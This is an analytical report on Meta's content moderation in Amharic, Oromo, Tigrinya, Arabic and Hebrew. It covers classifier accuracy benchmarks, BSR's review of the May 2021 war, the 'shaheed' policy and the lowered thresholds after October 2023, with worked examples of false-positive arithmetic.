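In October 2023 Amnesty International concluded that Meta had contributed to human rights abuses against Tigrayans by moderating too little and by promoting inflammatory posts. Its main evidence on promotion was a leaked document about measures short of removal, such as limiting a post's spread. According to the document, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to apply these measures broadly if they noticeably reduced "meaningful social interactions", the company's metric for comments and other engagement. Facebook planned only temporary experiments with them in Ethiopia.

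Amnesty interviewed Tigrayans, activists and former moderators, but relied largely on news reports for the contents of the leaked papers. One of its four case studies was about Tekle, an Amnesty employee. The papers are strong evidence that Facebook knew its coverage was poor, but they contain no estimate of how much hate speech it missed or how many more people saw hate speech because of its algorithms. Some of the problems Amnesty criticised were not failures of detection. In July 2021, for example, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a post that was still online two years later and had been shared more than 8,000 times.

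Meta told Amnesty in September 2023 that it could review posts in four Ethiopian languages and that in 2021 it had invested in detection and hired more Ethiopians. It rejected the report's findings but declined to discuss them in detail because of the lawsuit.

In the Raya Kobo decision, the Oversight Board asked Meta to commission an independent assessment, including a review of whether its language capabilities were adequate. Meta replied in January 2022 that it would look into whether this was feasible. It later described the recommendation as work it already did, according to the Oversight Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024), a decision about a call to violence that Facebook had missed.

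### Measured accuracy in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya

Researchers outside the company have measured how well other classifiers work in these languages. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 in fifteen African languages, mostly by searching for hateful, abusive or controversial terms. They trained native speakers to label each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. Four people labelled each Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya tweet, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

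The team measured agreement with a version of kappa, which subtracts the agreement that random labelling would produce. With three labels, the formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.63 for Amharic and Oromo, which means two annotators chose the same label about 75% of the time. For Tigrinya, kappa was 0.46, tied for the lowest of the fifteen languages, and two annotators chose the same label about 64% of the time. No classifier can match every annotator's labels when native speakers disagree this often.

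The researchers compared three approaches. They fine-tuned (further trained) four language models built for African languages on the labelled tweets. They also trained a smaller classifier on at most 20 examples, and gave ten general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, written instructions with zero to 20 examples. The best fine-tuned model was AfroXLMR-76L, trained on all fifteen languages together.

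The scores below are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The overall score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Swahili and Igbo, a Nigerian language, are among the languages with the highest scores.

| | Amharic | Oromo | Tigrinya | Swahili | Igbo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training tweets in the language | 3,467 | 3,517 | 3,547 | 14,760 | 3,419 |
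| Annotator agreement (kappa) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, overall | 76 | 70 | 74 | 90 | 88 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, hate only | 78 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 91 |
| GPT-4o with 20 examples, overall | 66 | 65 | 56 | 83 | 77 |
| GPT-4o with 20 examples, hate only | 68 | 73 | 64 | 80 | 75 |

Swahili had four times as much labelled training data as the Ethiopian languages. But Igbo had slightly less than the Ethiopian languages and still scored far higher, so the amount of data does not explain the whole gap. Igbo annotators agreed with each other more often, which may mean that the Igbo tweets were easier to judge.

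GPT-4o did particularly badly in Tigrinya. About 58% of the Tigrinya tweets were hateful, so a program that labeled every tweet hateful would get an F1 of about 73 for hate, well above GPT-4o's 64. When given no examples, two of the largest open models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, did no better than random guessing in Tigrinya. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

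These scores don't measure Facebook's own classifiers, which outsiders cannot run and which had different training data, rules and thresholds. But AfriHate suggests that Facebook could have built a usable classifier during the war. AfriBERTa, a model published in 2021, scored 70 in Amharic and 73 in both Oromo and Tigrinya after fine-tuning on about 3,500 tweets per language. Facebook could have paid to label many times that number.

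The scores would also be much worse on an ordinary stream of posts. Hateful tweets make up 45% of the Amharic collection, whereas Tonneau and colleagues put the average across eight other languages at 0.29%. If the fine-tuned model's precision and recall for Amharic hate are both 78%, it wrongly flags about 18% of the tweets that are not hateful. At a prevalence of 0.29%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1%. That estimate is too low, because everyday posts are easier to tell from hate than tweets found by searching for charged words. But it helps explain why Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models built on their data for automated removal, and want native or near-native speakers to check what the models flag. Functional tests can also show which kinds of sentence a model gets wrong, which the average scores do not.

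## Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram in May 2021

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, Facebook's best-documented errors were hateful posts that it missed. During a short war between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Facebook and Instagram also wrongly removed Arabic posts, many by Palestinians, while leaving up more hate speech in Hebrew. BSR, the consultancy that had assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar, then reviewed moderation in both languages, this time with access to internal data on the company's enforcement.

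### The war and the first complaints

In April 2021 Palestinians began protesting against the eviction of families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. On 7 May Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, during prayers. Hamas, which governed Gaza, fired rockets into Israel, and Israel bombed Gaza until the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 20 May. The bombing killed 254 Palestinians, and 12 people died in Israel.

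Palestinians used Facebook and Instagram to show evictions, injuries and bombed houses, and many complained that their posts were disappearing. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, recorded about 500 violations of users' rights. Activists organised a campaign of one-star reviews that cut the Facebook app's rating in Google's store from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month. More than 170 Facebook employees asked the company to address what they saw as bias.

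To test the complaints independently of Facebook, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted. They received 448, most of them about the conflict. Ten other Arabic speakers then judged each post, first against Facebook's published rules and then by their own opinion. About 60% thought the posts broke no rule, and 71% would have left them up. The difference suggests that some annotators thought a removal followed the rules but disagreed with the rules. People are more likely to submit posts whose deletion they resent, so neither figure is an error rate for Arabic removals in general.

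### What BSR examined

In September 2021 the Oversight Board ruled that Facebook should not have removed an Al Jazeera post that a user had shared, according to the Board's case summary, *Shared Al Jazeera post* (2022). Facebook had already restored the post. The Board also asked the company to hire someone with no ties to either side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to check whether its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, including automated moderation, was free of bias. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, had already begun planning a review and chose BSR to conduct it.

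BSR worked on it from September 2021 to April 2022 and combined four kinds of evidence:

- interviews with Meta staff, and with affected people and organisations in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere
- data on Arabic and Hebrew review cases (Meta calls them "jobs") that originated in Israel or Palestine
- data on enforcement actions, both by human reviewers and by software
- the files of individual removals and account restrictions.

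BSR used the interviews to identify what might have gone wrong and the data to check whether those accounts fitted the overall pattern. It published the results in September 2022 as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*.

The published review contains almost no numbers. BSR withheld the enforcement data because it considered them too unreliable for formal publication, and it gave no sample sizes or error rates. Another team with the same access could repeat the general approach, but outsiders cannot recalculate the results. BSR also relied on what Meta chose to supply, and it says in a disclaimer that the findings are not an audit.

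Meta estimated the prevalence of violating posts for whole language markets, such as all Arabic, but not for individual countries. So even with inside access, BSR could not establish how many posts should have been removed in Israel and Palestine in either language. It could still find individual mistakes and compare how often they turned up.

### More wrong removals in Arabic, more misses in Hebrew

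BSR found both over-enforcement and under-enforcement in both languages, but in different proportions.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals per user | More | Fewer |
| Violating posts left up | Some | More |
| Potentially violating posts found proactively | Significantly higher rate | Lower rate |
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes | No |
| Reviewers | Possibly unfamiliar with the post's dialect | Familiar with the language, but too few |

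BSR compared wrongful removals per user because Israel and Palestine have different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers. This is not the same as comparing false-positive rates. The number of posts a user wrongly loses depends on two things:

wrongful removals per user = harmless posts per user × false-positive rate

If Arabic speakers posted twice as much as Hebrew speakers during the bombing, they would lose twice as many harmless posts even if the system were equally accurate in both languages. BSR also had no data on how often posts in each language actually broke the rules. Its comparison shows that Arabic speakers bore a larger burden of wrongful removals, but not how much of that burden came from a less accurate classifier.

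The gap in proactive detection is easier to explain. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, so it depended more on users to report Hebrew posts. Its rules on terrorist organisations, which partly follow American law, also gave its software more to look for in Arabic. In the weeks before the war, Meta had lost some of its Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators. Cases then rose to as much as ten times the usual number on peak days, and staff told BSR there were too few reviewers in both languages.

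The evidence that Meta missed violating posts is weaker than the evidence that it wrongly removed posts. Meta had no measure of under-enforcement, so BSR inferred that it occurred in Hebrew from interviews and internal material. BSR also found that Meta made errors in the opposite direction, leaving up some Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis and wrongly restricting some Israeli accounts.

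Palestinians lost posts about what was happening to them, while more of the Hebrew posts attacking them stayed online. Missed hate speech also harmed Jewish users. Organisations that track antisemitism found posts that clearly broke Meta's rules but had not been removed, some of them in smaller European languages that the company's staff did not know well enough. Meta recorded how severe hate speech was but not whom it attacked, so it could not tell whether antisemitic posts had become more common during the war.

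### Arabic dialects and the leaked error figures

BSR suggested two causes for the wrongful removals in Arabic. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect, and its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects. The causes are connected because reviewers' decisions train the classifiers. If reviewers from another region misread a Palestinian expression as a threat, the classifiers learn to flag it. BSR thought moderation might be more precise in Hebrew, a more standardised language spoken mainly in Israel, because Hebrew reviewers are fluent and very likely to understand the context.

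BSR measured neither cause and recommended that Meta investigate both. The internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked provide stronger evidence on the reviewers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story, describes how contractors recruited Arabic reviewers in places such as Casablanca without sponsoring work visas. Most of the reviewers were therefore Moroccan. Moroccan Arabic contains French and Berber words, Egyptian Arabic has some Turkish ones, and speakers of some dialects cannot understand each other. Written posts don't avoid this problem, because the spoken dialects have no standard spelling.

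The Casablanca office had claimed in a survey that it could handle every dialect. According to one internal document, its reviewers commonly handled posts from outside north-west Africa but should not have. Hardly any reviewers knew Iraqi Arabic, although Iraq had the region's highest reported volume of hate speech.

The leaked documents also contain three error figures, each with a different denominator.

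| Reported error | Share of what? | Who made the error? |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | Apparently, inoffensive Arabic posts that reviewers assessed for terrorist content | Reviewers, according to the Associated Press |
| 90% | One set of posts in Egyptian dialect | Reviewers |
| Nearly half | Arabic takedown decisions that went to appeal | Facebook's moderation overall |

The Associated Press did not report how many posts each of these figures covered or how Facebook selected the posts. The 77% figure is the most widely repeated and the least clear. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* attributes it to detection algorithms instead of reviewers, citing a different press report.

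It also matters whether the 77% is a share of harmless posts or of flagged posts. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 posts, of which 900 are harmless and 100 support terrorism. If they wrongly flag 77% of the harmless posts, they produce 693 false positives. Even if they also catch all 100 harmful posts, their precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 13%. If 77% of the flags are wrong, precision is 23%. Facebook did not remove 77% of all harmless Arabic posts on either reading, because most posts never reach a reviewer.

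The figure for appeals covers only contested decisions. Users who know that a removal was correct have little reason to appeal, so the share of errors would be higher among appeals than among all removals. The leaked documents predate May 2021. They show that Facebook had serious problems with Arabic before the war, but they do not give error rates for the war itself.

Some users evaded the software by writing Arabic without its dots, as scribes did in the early centuries of Islam. Letters such as those for *b*, *t* and *th* usually share one shape and differ only in the number and position of their dots. A practised reader can work out the missing dots from context, but dotless words are rare in the training data of a classifier trained on ordinary spelling. According to the leaked documents, the trick evaded hate speech detection on Instagram. The classifier could therefore miss harmful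 posts in dotless script while still removing harmless ones in normal spelling.

### The blocked #AlAqsa hashtag

On 11 May, four days after the police entered the mosque, users reported that Instagram was blocking #AlAqsa, a hashtag they had been using to share news from the site. Facebook apologised and said its algorithms had confused the mosque with the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed Palestinian group.

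BSR found that an employee in the company's outsourced services had mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Brigade. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results. No specialist at the company had to approve such additions.

A block list acts on every match regardless of context, much as Facebook's filter for "kalar" did in Burmese, so a more accurate Arabic classifier would not have prevented this error. By September 2022 Meta had changed the process so that internal teams must approve any keywords contractors propose.

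### False strikes and lost reach

When Meta removes a post for breaking a rule, it can also record a strike against the account, and accumulated strikes lead to penalties. If the removal was wrong, the user has a false strike, and the mistake then affects posts that nobody has objected to.

The penalty depended on which rule a user broke. BSR describes two common penalties for violations such as hate speech or incitement. Meta could make an account harder to find, so that other users had to type its exact name, or place the account's posts lower in people's feeds. It told users about the first penalty but not the second. Violations of the policy on Dangerous Individuals and Organizations, which covered terrorist groups and praise for them, led to longer or additional restrictions, such as a ban on creating adverts. Meta thus treated praise for a listed group as more serious than incitement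 to violence.

Because strikes add up, a moderate difference in accuracy can become a large difference in penalties. The two imaginary languages in the first section had false-positive rates of 1% and 3%. If every wrongful removal brought a strike and each user published 50 harmless posts, 1.4% of users in the better-served language would collect three or more false strikes, compared with 19% in the other. Tripling the error rate therefore makes three or more strikes almost 14 times as likely. This calculation treats errors as independent, but real errors probably cluster among people who keep writing about the same subject, such as journalists covering Hamas.

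Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, lost an account with 200,000 followers during the 2014 war. By 2020 he had started again 17 times. He had tried avoiding the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner" and putting symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names.

A successful appeal cancels the strike as well as the removal. BSR reported that users who did not appeal still had their false strikes when it finished its review. Meta never answered 1,355 of the 2,828 appeals that 7amleh made to it over five years, according to *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021-2025*, a report for the group (Cristiano, 2026).

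Cristiano's wider collection of 3,520 complaints suggests that penalties on whole accounts are common. Suspensions made up 34% of the cases and restrictions 30%, compared with 25% for content removals. Where Cristiano could identify the rule applied, 57% of cases involved the rule on dangerous organisations. However, users chose which cases to submit, and only 620 included a screenshot of both the decision and the content that led to it, so nobody can check whether Meta was right in most of them.

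Strikes were only one reason that posts reached fewer people in May 2021. Meta had also reduced the visibility of repeatedly reshared posts in Israel and Palestine, whatever their subject, to slow the spread of possible incitement. On 5 and 6 May, technical faults affected Instagram stories worldwide. A Palestinian whose posts suddenly reached fewer people could not tell which of these was the cause.

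### Whether the bias was intentional

The Oversight Board had asked whether moderation was free of bias without defining bias. BSR distinguished intentional bias, in which a company deliberately treats some people differently, from unintentional bias, in which a rule or process that looks neutral affects some people more than others. It found several instances of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. It found no evidence that Meta had sought to benefit or harm any group, or that the teams in charge acted out of racial or religious hostility.

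Some of this bias came from the rules. American law forbids companies to give "material support" to foreign organisations that the government has designated as terrorist, and these designations fall disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Meta incorporated the designations into its own list. Hamas, which governed Gaza, was on the list, and Meta made no exception for praise of a listed group's work in government. A resident of Gaza who praised the local authorities for repairing a road could therefore break Meta's rules, while an Israeli who praised a local council for the same thing would not. Even a classifier that applied the rules perfectly would reproduce this inequality.

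The rest came from the moderation system's uneven classifiers and its poor matching of posts to reviewers. Better data and staffing could reduce this part without changing the rules.

Dozens of rights organisations, including 7amleh, Access Now and Human Rights Watch, welcomed the review in a joint statement but rejected its conclusion that the bias was unintentional. They had been warning Meta about the effects on Palestinians for years. They argued that even if the bias had begun by accident, it became intentional once the company knew about it and did not act.

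BSR looked for a purpose, while the organisations considered it enough that Facebook knew of the problem and did not act. The leaked documents support the organisations' claim that the company knew, since Facebook staff had already written that it was wrongly enforcing its counterterrorism rules in Arabic and limiting political speech. It is less clear whether the company had failed to act. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had spent two years recruiting more people who knew local dialects, but admitted that it had more to do in Arabic.

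The organisations also thought BSR had underestimated the Israeli government's role. According to their statement, an Israeli cyber unit sends Meta tens of thousands of voluntary takedown requests a year, and Meta has historically complied with about 90% of them. Ashraf Zeitoon, Facebook's head of policy for the region until 2017, told the Associated Press that the requests overwhelmed the system and caused mistakes in Israel's favour. Facebook denied removing posts solely because of Israeli pressure.

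A 90% compliance rate could mean many wrongful removals or few, depending on how many of the requests concerned posts that broke the rules. Someone would have to check a sample of the requests to find out. BSR recommended only that Meta publish how many such requests it receives, and in December 2025 the company was still building the systems to count them.

### The Hebrew classifier

BSR made 21 recommendations, and one of the first that Meta acted on concerned Hebrew. In its response to the review, Meta (2022) said it had launched a classifier to find and act on Hebrew posts that broke its rules. It added that accurate classifiers need large amounts of data, which makes them harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages.

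Lack of data soon limited where Meta could use the classifier. In September 2023 the company told the Oversight Board that it had met its goal for Hebrew. But shortly after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments, according to the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) found that some of Meta's tools lacked enough Hebrew data to work well and struggled with Palestinian Arabic. Comments are often short and depend on the post above them, so a classifier trained mainly on longer posts may work less well on them.

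Meta also checked its Hebrew decisions less systematically than its Arabic ones. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) describes a quality programme in which experts re-examine decisions by moderators and software and calculate a score called policy precision. In spring 2024 the programme covered Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, but not Hebrew. Internal documents called scoring "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions, and a former employee attributed this to a shortage of Hebrew-speaking reviewers. Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew speakers.

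The former employee suspected that this difference led to over-enforcement in Arabic. That does not follow directly, since Meta was better placed to notice its mistakes in Arabic than in Hebrew. A precision score for Hebrew would also not have measured the main problem there, which was hateful posts that neither software nor users flagged, because those posts gave the experts no decision to grade.

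The rights organisations had asked for a Hebrew lexicon of hate speech after 7amleh recorded 15 times as much violent speech in May 2021 as in the same weeks of 2020. A lexicon needs less data than a classifier, but it misses hostility expressed in ordinary words and flags people who quote a slur to condemn it.

### Sending Arabic posts to the right reviewers

BSR recommended that Meta send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect and consider building a dialect-specific classifier. Meta began experimenting with dialect classifiers in 2022, but said their purpose was to identify a post's dialect to help with routing. A classifier that can identify a post as Palestinian is not necessarily any better at detecting whether it is a threat.

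Two years later, Meta still had not finished its system for routing Arabic posts by dialect. The system detects a post's dialect and gives priority to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta (2024) reported that an internal assessment had found the routing would make moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise. Meta launched the system in November 2024, more than three years after the war.

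The change directly addresses the failure described in the leaked documents, but only for posts that go to a human reviewer. A classifier that removes a Palestinian post automatically can still make the same mistake. The post's dialect must also be classified, which is difficult for the many short posts that contain no word distinguishing one dialect from another. Over time the automated system could improve too, since reviewers who understand a dialect should produce better training labels.

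### Meta's final update

Meta published its last progress report on the review in December 2025, covering work through June. Meta had already carried out four of the recommendations by September 2022, so the table lists them as complete throughout, as Meta did in its final update.

| Meta's update | Complete | In progress | No further action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2023 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| September 2024 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
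| December 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Meta (2025) describes the 16 as fully implemented, but its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation of what it had promised. For example, BSR had asked for more staff and resources in the channel through which outside organisations report urgent cases, and Meta had promised to do this in part. It marked the item complete after clarifying the channel's scope and improving the reporting tools, but did not mention additional staff.

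Other completed items changed the rules that had produced many of the strikes. In January 2024 Meta replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", and it allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. It also stopped giving strikes for unclear references to certain banned events and ideologies. It still removes these posts, but a mistaken removal does not reduce the reach of the user's later posts. Meta later changed how it treats the word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", as part of the same revision of its rules.

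Meta took no further action on four recommendations. In 2022 it refused to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media, and by September 2023 it had dropped a second recommendation after assessing its feasibility. In the final update it gave up on explaining strikes in more detail, citing higher priorities, and on tracking hate speech by target group, citing limited resources. Without that tracking, Meta still cannot measure whether its systems leave up more hate speech against one group, such as Palestinians or Jews, than against another.

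The update contains no error rates from before or after the changes. Meta writes that it expects dialect routing to reduce mistakes, but does not report whether it has. Meta could test this by taking random samples of Palestinian Arabic posts from before and after November 2024, having Palestinian speakers judge them, and comparing the share of harmless posts it had removed in each period. But a fall in errors might instead be due to Meta's worldwide cutback in automated enforcement in January 2025, two months after the routing began. To separate the effects, Meta would need to compare posts that went through the new routing with similar posts from the same weeks that did not.

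## The word "shaheed" and Arabic enforcement after October 2023

The Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", has probably led to more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word or phrase. Until 2024, Meta treated it as praise whenever a user applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous organisations and individuals. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the scores at which its software hid comments and removed posts. The rule and the lower thresholds both led Meta to act on more harmless posts, without any change in the classifiers.

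### How one word produces false positives

Arabic speakers use "shaheed" for people who die in war, accidents or natural disasters, or while performing a religious duty. The word can also mean "witness", and it is both a first name and a surname. Many other languages have borrowed it. New Zealand's government used the plural, *shuhada*, for the people killed in the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks.

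Meta removed posts that applied the word to a listed person or a member of a listed organisation, but did not ban the word outright. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, a policy opinion published in March 2024, explains that Meta made no exception for news, neutral discussion or condemnation, although it allowed these exceptions for other mentions of listed people. Under this rule, Meta would remove a government's announcement of a listed person's death, an activist's post condemning that person's execution without trial, or a complaint about the state of a road named after a listed "shaheed".

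A better classifier would not have prevented these removals. Suppose users call listed people "shaheed" in 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 praise violence. Software that finds every use removes all 10,000 posts, including 8,000 harmless ones, so its precision for harmful posts is 20%. Software that finds half of them removes about 4,000 harmless posts, so better detection makes over-enforcement worse. Auditors who graded decisions against Meta's rule would miss the problem, because all 10,000 removals follow the rule.

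The Board thought the ban also caused mistakes under Meta's own rule, because it made reviewers and software less likely to account for context. For example, a user might call a relative killed in a terrorist attack "shaheed" and condemn the attackers by name. Such a post breaks no rule, but it contains both the word and a listed name. Users could not reliably avoid this combination because Meta keeps its list secret. A removal also brought a severe strike, which leads to suspension faster than an ordinary one.

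### The evidence on removals

Meta began reconsidering the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023, it asked the Board for advice (Meta, 2023). The Board had almost finished its opinion when the war began, but delayed publication to study how people were using the word during the conflict.

The opinion's strongest evidence is Meta's admission that it "may be over-enforcing on significant amounts of speech", particularly among Arabic speakers. Meta could see the removed posts and had little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes. The opinion does not report how many posts Meta removed or what share were harmless.

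The Oversight Board also commissioned an analysis of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word after 7 October. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties in Gaza without mentioning a listed person or organisation. This shows that "shaheed" is an ordinary word for the dead, but the analysis covered only posts that Meta had left online. Meta was supposed to remove posts that called Hamas fighters "shaheed", so the sample would be missing most of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many removed posts were harmless. In July 2024 the Board said the policy had led to unfair removals for millions of users, but gave no data for that number.

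A minority of the Board disagreed with the opinion. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to glorify attackers, which can help them recruit. Others thought that without good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals, Meta should prioritise safety. The majority accepted that some uses of the word were praise, but found no research showing that it caused violence. CyberWell's *Shaheed*, a critical response from a group that monitors online antisemitism, describes the Board as loosening the rules on glorifying violence.

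### The Board's test and Meta's new rule

Meta had proposed six "signals of violence" that would justify removing a post that called a listed person "shaheed". The Board kept two of them and narrowed a third.

| Signal proposed by Meta | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Image of a weapon | Keep |
| Stating an intent to use or carry a weapon, or urging others to | Keep |
| Reference to a real violent incident | Limit to attacks that Meta has listed |
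| Military language | Drop |
| Reference to arson, looting or other destruction | Drop |
| Threats or calls for violence against people | Drop, because another rule already covers them |

Under the Board's test, Meta would remove a post only if it contained one of the three remaining signals or broke another rule, such as the ban on glorifying violence. Even a post with a signal could stay up if it reported on the listed person, discussed them neutrally or condemned them. This exception matters for journalists because reports on a militant's death often include a picture of the person with a gun.

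The new rule is harder to apply than the old one because reviewers must judge context instead of checking only the word and the name. In its response to the Board, *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024), Meta worried that reviewers would struggle to tell whether a post with a photograph of an armed man was neutral discussion. Meta then tried the three signals on a sample of real posts from the main markets where the word is used. It concluded that the signals caught the most harmful posts without restricting too much speech, and accepted the three-signal test in July 2024. It did not publish the sample size or any error rates.

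By October 2024 Meta had changed its internal instructions, and it promised to update its public rule, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, in 2025. But the public rule mentions neither "shaheed" nor the three signals, and it still says that Meta removes posts about listed people when the user's intention is unclear.

The only published measure of the change comes from the Oversight Board's data team, which used 31,498 posts to compare March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that the daily number of posts containing "shaheed" with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% between the two periods. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) presents the increase as the impact of the new rule.

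The comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule change from the effects of other events. Israel killed Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in October 2024, which would have prompted many posts using the word under any rule. In January 2025, also during the second period, Meta reduced its automated enforcement worldwide. The count also covers every use of "shaheed", including those the old rule allowed. A sample of removed posts from before and after the change would have been better evidence, but the Board's team could see only posts that were still online.

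The Board also asked Meta to publish accuracy figures for this policy's classifiers that could be compared across languages. Meta replied that it had begun measuring accuracy for different types of violation within the policy, rather than only for the policy as a whole. It refused to share the results, citing unspecified limitations.

### Lower thresholds in October 2023

In the days after the Hamas attack, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta's software normally hid a comment only if its classifier put the chance of a violation at 80% or more. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, reports that Meta first lowered this threshold to 40% for several countries in the region, including Israel and Lebanon, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories when hostile comments kept appearing from there. Muslim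 employees objected on an internal forum. A spokesperson told the Journal that Meta had made the second reduction because more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules.

The following hypothetical example shows how a lower threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. A well-calibrated classifier screens 20,000 comments, 2,000 of which break the rules.

| Threshold | Violating comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
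|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 900 | 100 | 45% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 1,500 | 500 | 75% | 75% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 1,825 | 1,175 | 91% | 61% | 6.5% |

The reduction from 40% to 25% hides 325 more violating comments and 675 more harmless ones. These numbers depend on how many comments fall into each range of scores. But with any well-calibrated classifier, comments that score between 25% and 40% are harmless 60% to 75% of the time, so this reduction must hide more harmless comments than violating ones.

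A higher rate of violations does not by itself justify a lower threshold. If the scores are well calibrated, a comment that scores 30% is equally likely to break the rules whether it comes from Gaza or Tel Aviv. With the two thresholds Meta chose, Meta would hide the comment from Gaza and show the one from Tel Aviv. A lower threshold could be fair if the classifier scored violating comments in Palestinian Arabic too low. This is possible, since the Journal also reported that Meta's tools performed poorly on the dialect, but Meta has not published the calibration data that would show whether it happened. Meta may also have wanted to limit the total number of hateful comments people saw, and accepted more mistakes in the place that produced the most.

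Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing posts. In December 2023, the Oversight Board found that this had reduced the risk of harmful content but made wrongful removals more likely, according to Today in the Markets' *Meta faces accusations over content moderation in Israel-Hamas conflict*, which reproduces a Financial Times report. In one of the Board's cases, a Facebook user posted a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, so that people would understand the horror of the attack. Meta removed the video but later reversed the decision. The lower thresholds therefore also affected people documenting attacks on Israelis.

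Meta intended the changes to be temporary, but as of 11 December, two months after the attack, it had not restored the earlier thresholds, according to a Board decision in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Meta withheld strikes when its software removed a video for matching one in a bank of banned material. This kept some wrongful removals from leading to account restrictions, but did not bring the posts back.

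### Human Rights Watch's collection of complaints

In October 2023 Human Rights Watch asked social media users to report censorship of posts about Israel and Palestine. It published the request in English, Arabic and Hebrew on Instagram, X and TikTok, and invited reports about any viewpoint. Users emailed screenshots of the post and of any notice from the platform, along with the date, the country and the result of any appeal.

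By 28 November, Human Rights Watch had received 1,285 reports. Its researchers excluded those that lacked evidence or were unrelated to Israel or Palestine. They also excluded posts that might incite violence or hatred, and posts they could not confirm were peaceful. This left 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries, of which 1,049 involved support for Palestinians and one involved support for Israel.

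The cases included deleted posts, suspended accounts and limits on commenting or following. Several hundred users also reported "shadow banning", in which a platform shows a user's posts to fewer people without telling the user. Some supported this with convincing before-and-after figures, but others only suspected it. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal because the appeal option was missing or did not work.

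The most common reason Meta gave was spam. Instagram and Facebook repeatedly removed comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" under the spam rule. In hundreds of other cases, Meta used its rule on dangerous organisations to remove content that mentioned Hamas neutrally. Instagram also cited nudity or sexual activity when it removed a picture of a dead father holding his dead daughter, although both were clothed.

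Human Rights Watch concluded that the censorship was "systemic and global". Its collection of reports is good evidence that the same mistakes happened to many people in many countries, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate. A false-positive rate would require the number of harmless posts about the war, including those Meta left up. Precision would require a sample of everything Meta removed, including the rule-breaking posts that the researchers deliberately excluded. Of the 1,285 reports, 1,050 (82%) passed the group's checks, but that share does not measure Meta's accuracy.

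The ratio of 1,049 to one also depends on who saw the request, who trusted Human Rights Watch and how many people posted in support of each side, so it does not measure how differently Meta treated the two sides. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the cases were not necessarily representative. Moderation may also have affected the sample, since dozens of users said they could not share, like or comment on the request because Instagram treated their activity as spam.

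Most of the posts were in English, which limits what the study shows about Arabic classifiers. It does document one clear language error, in which Instagram's automatic translation inserted "terrorist" into the profiles of some Palestinian users whose Arabic text combined "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the phrase "praise be to God". Meta apologised and blamed a bug.

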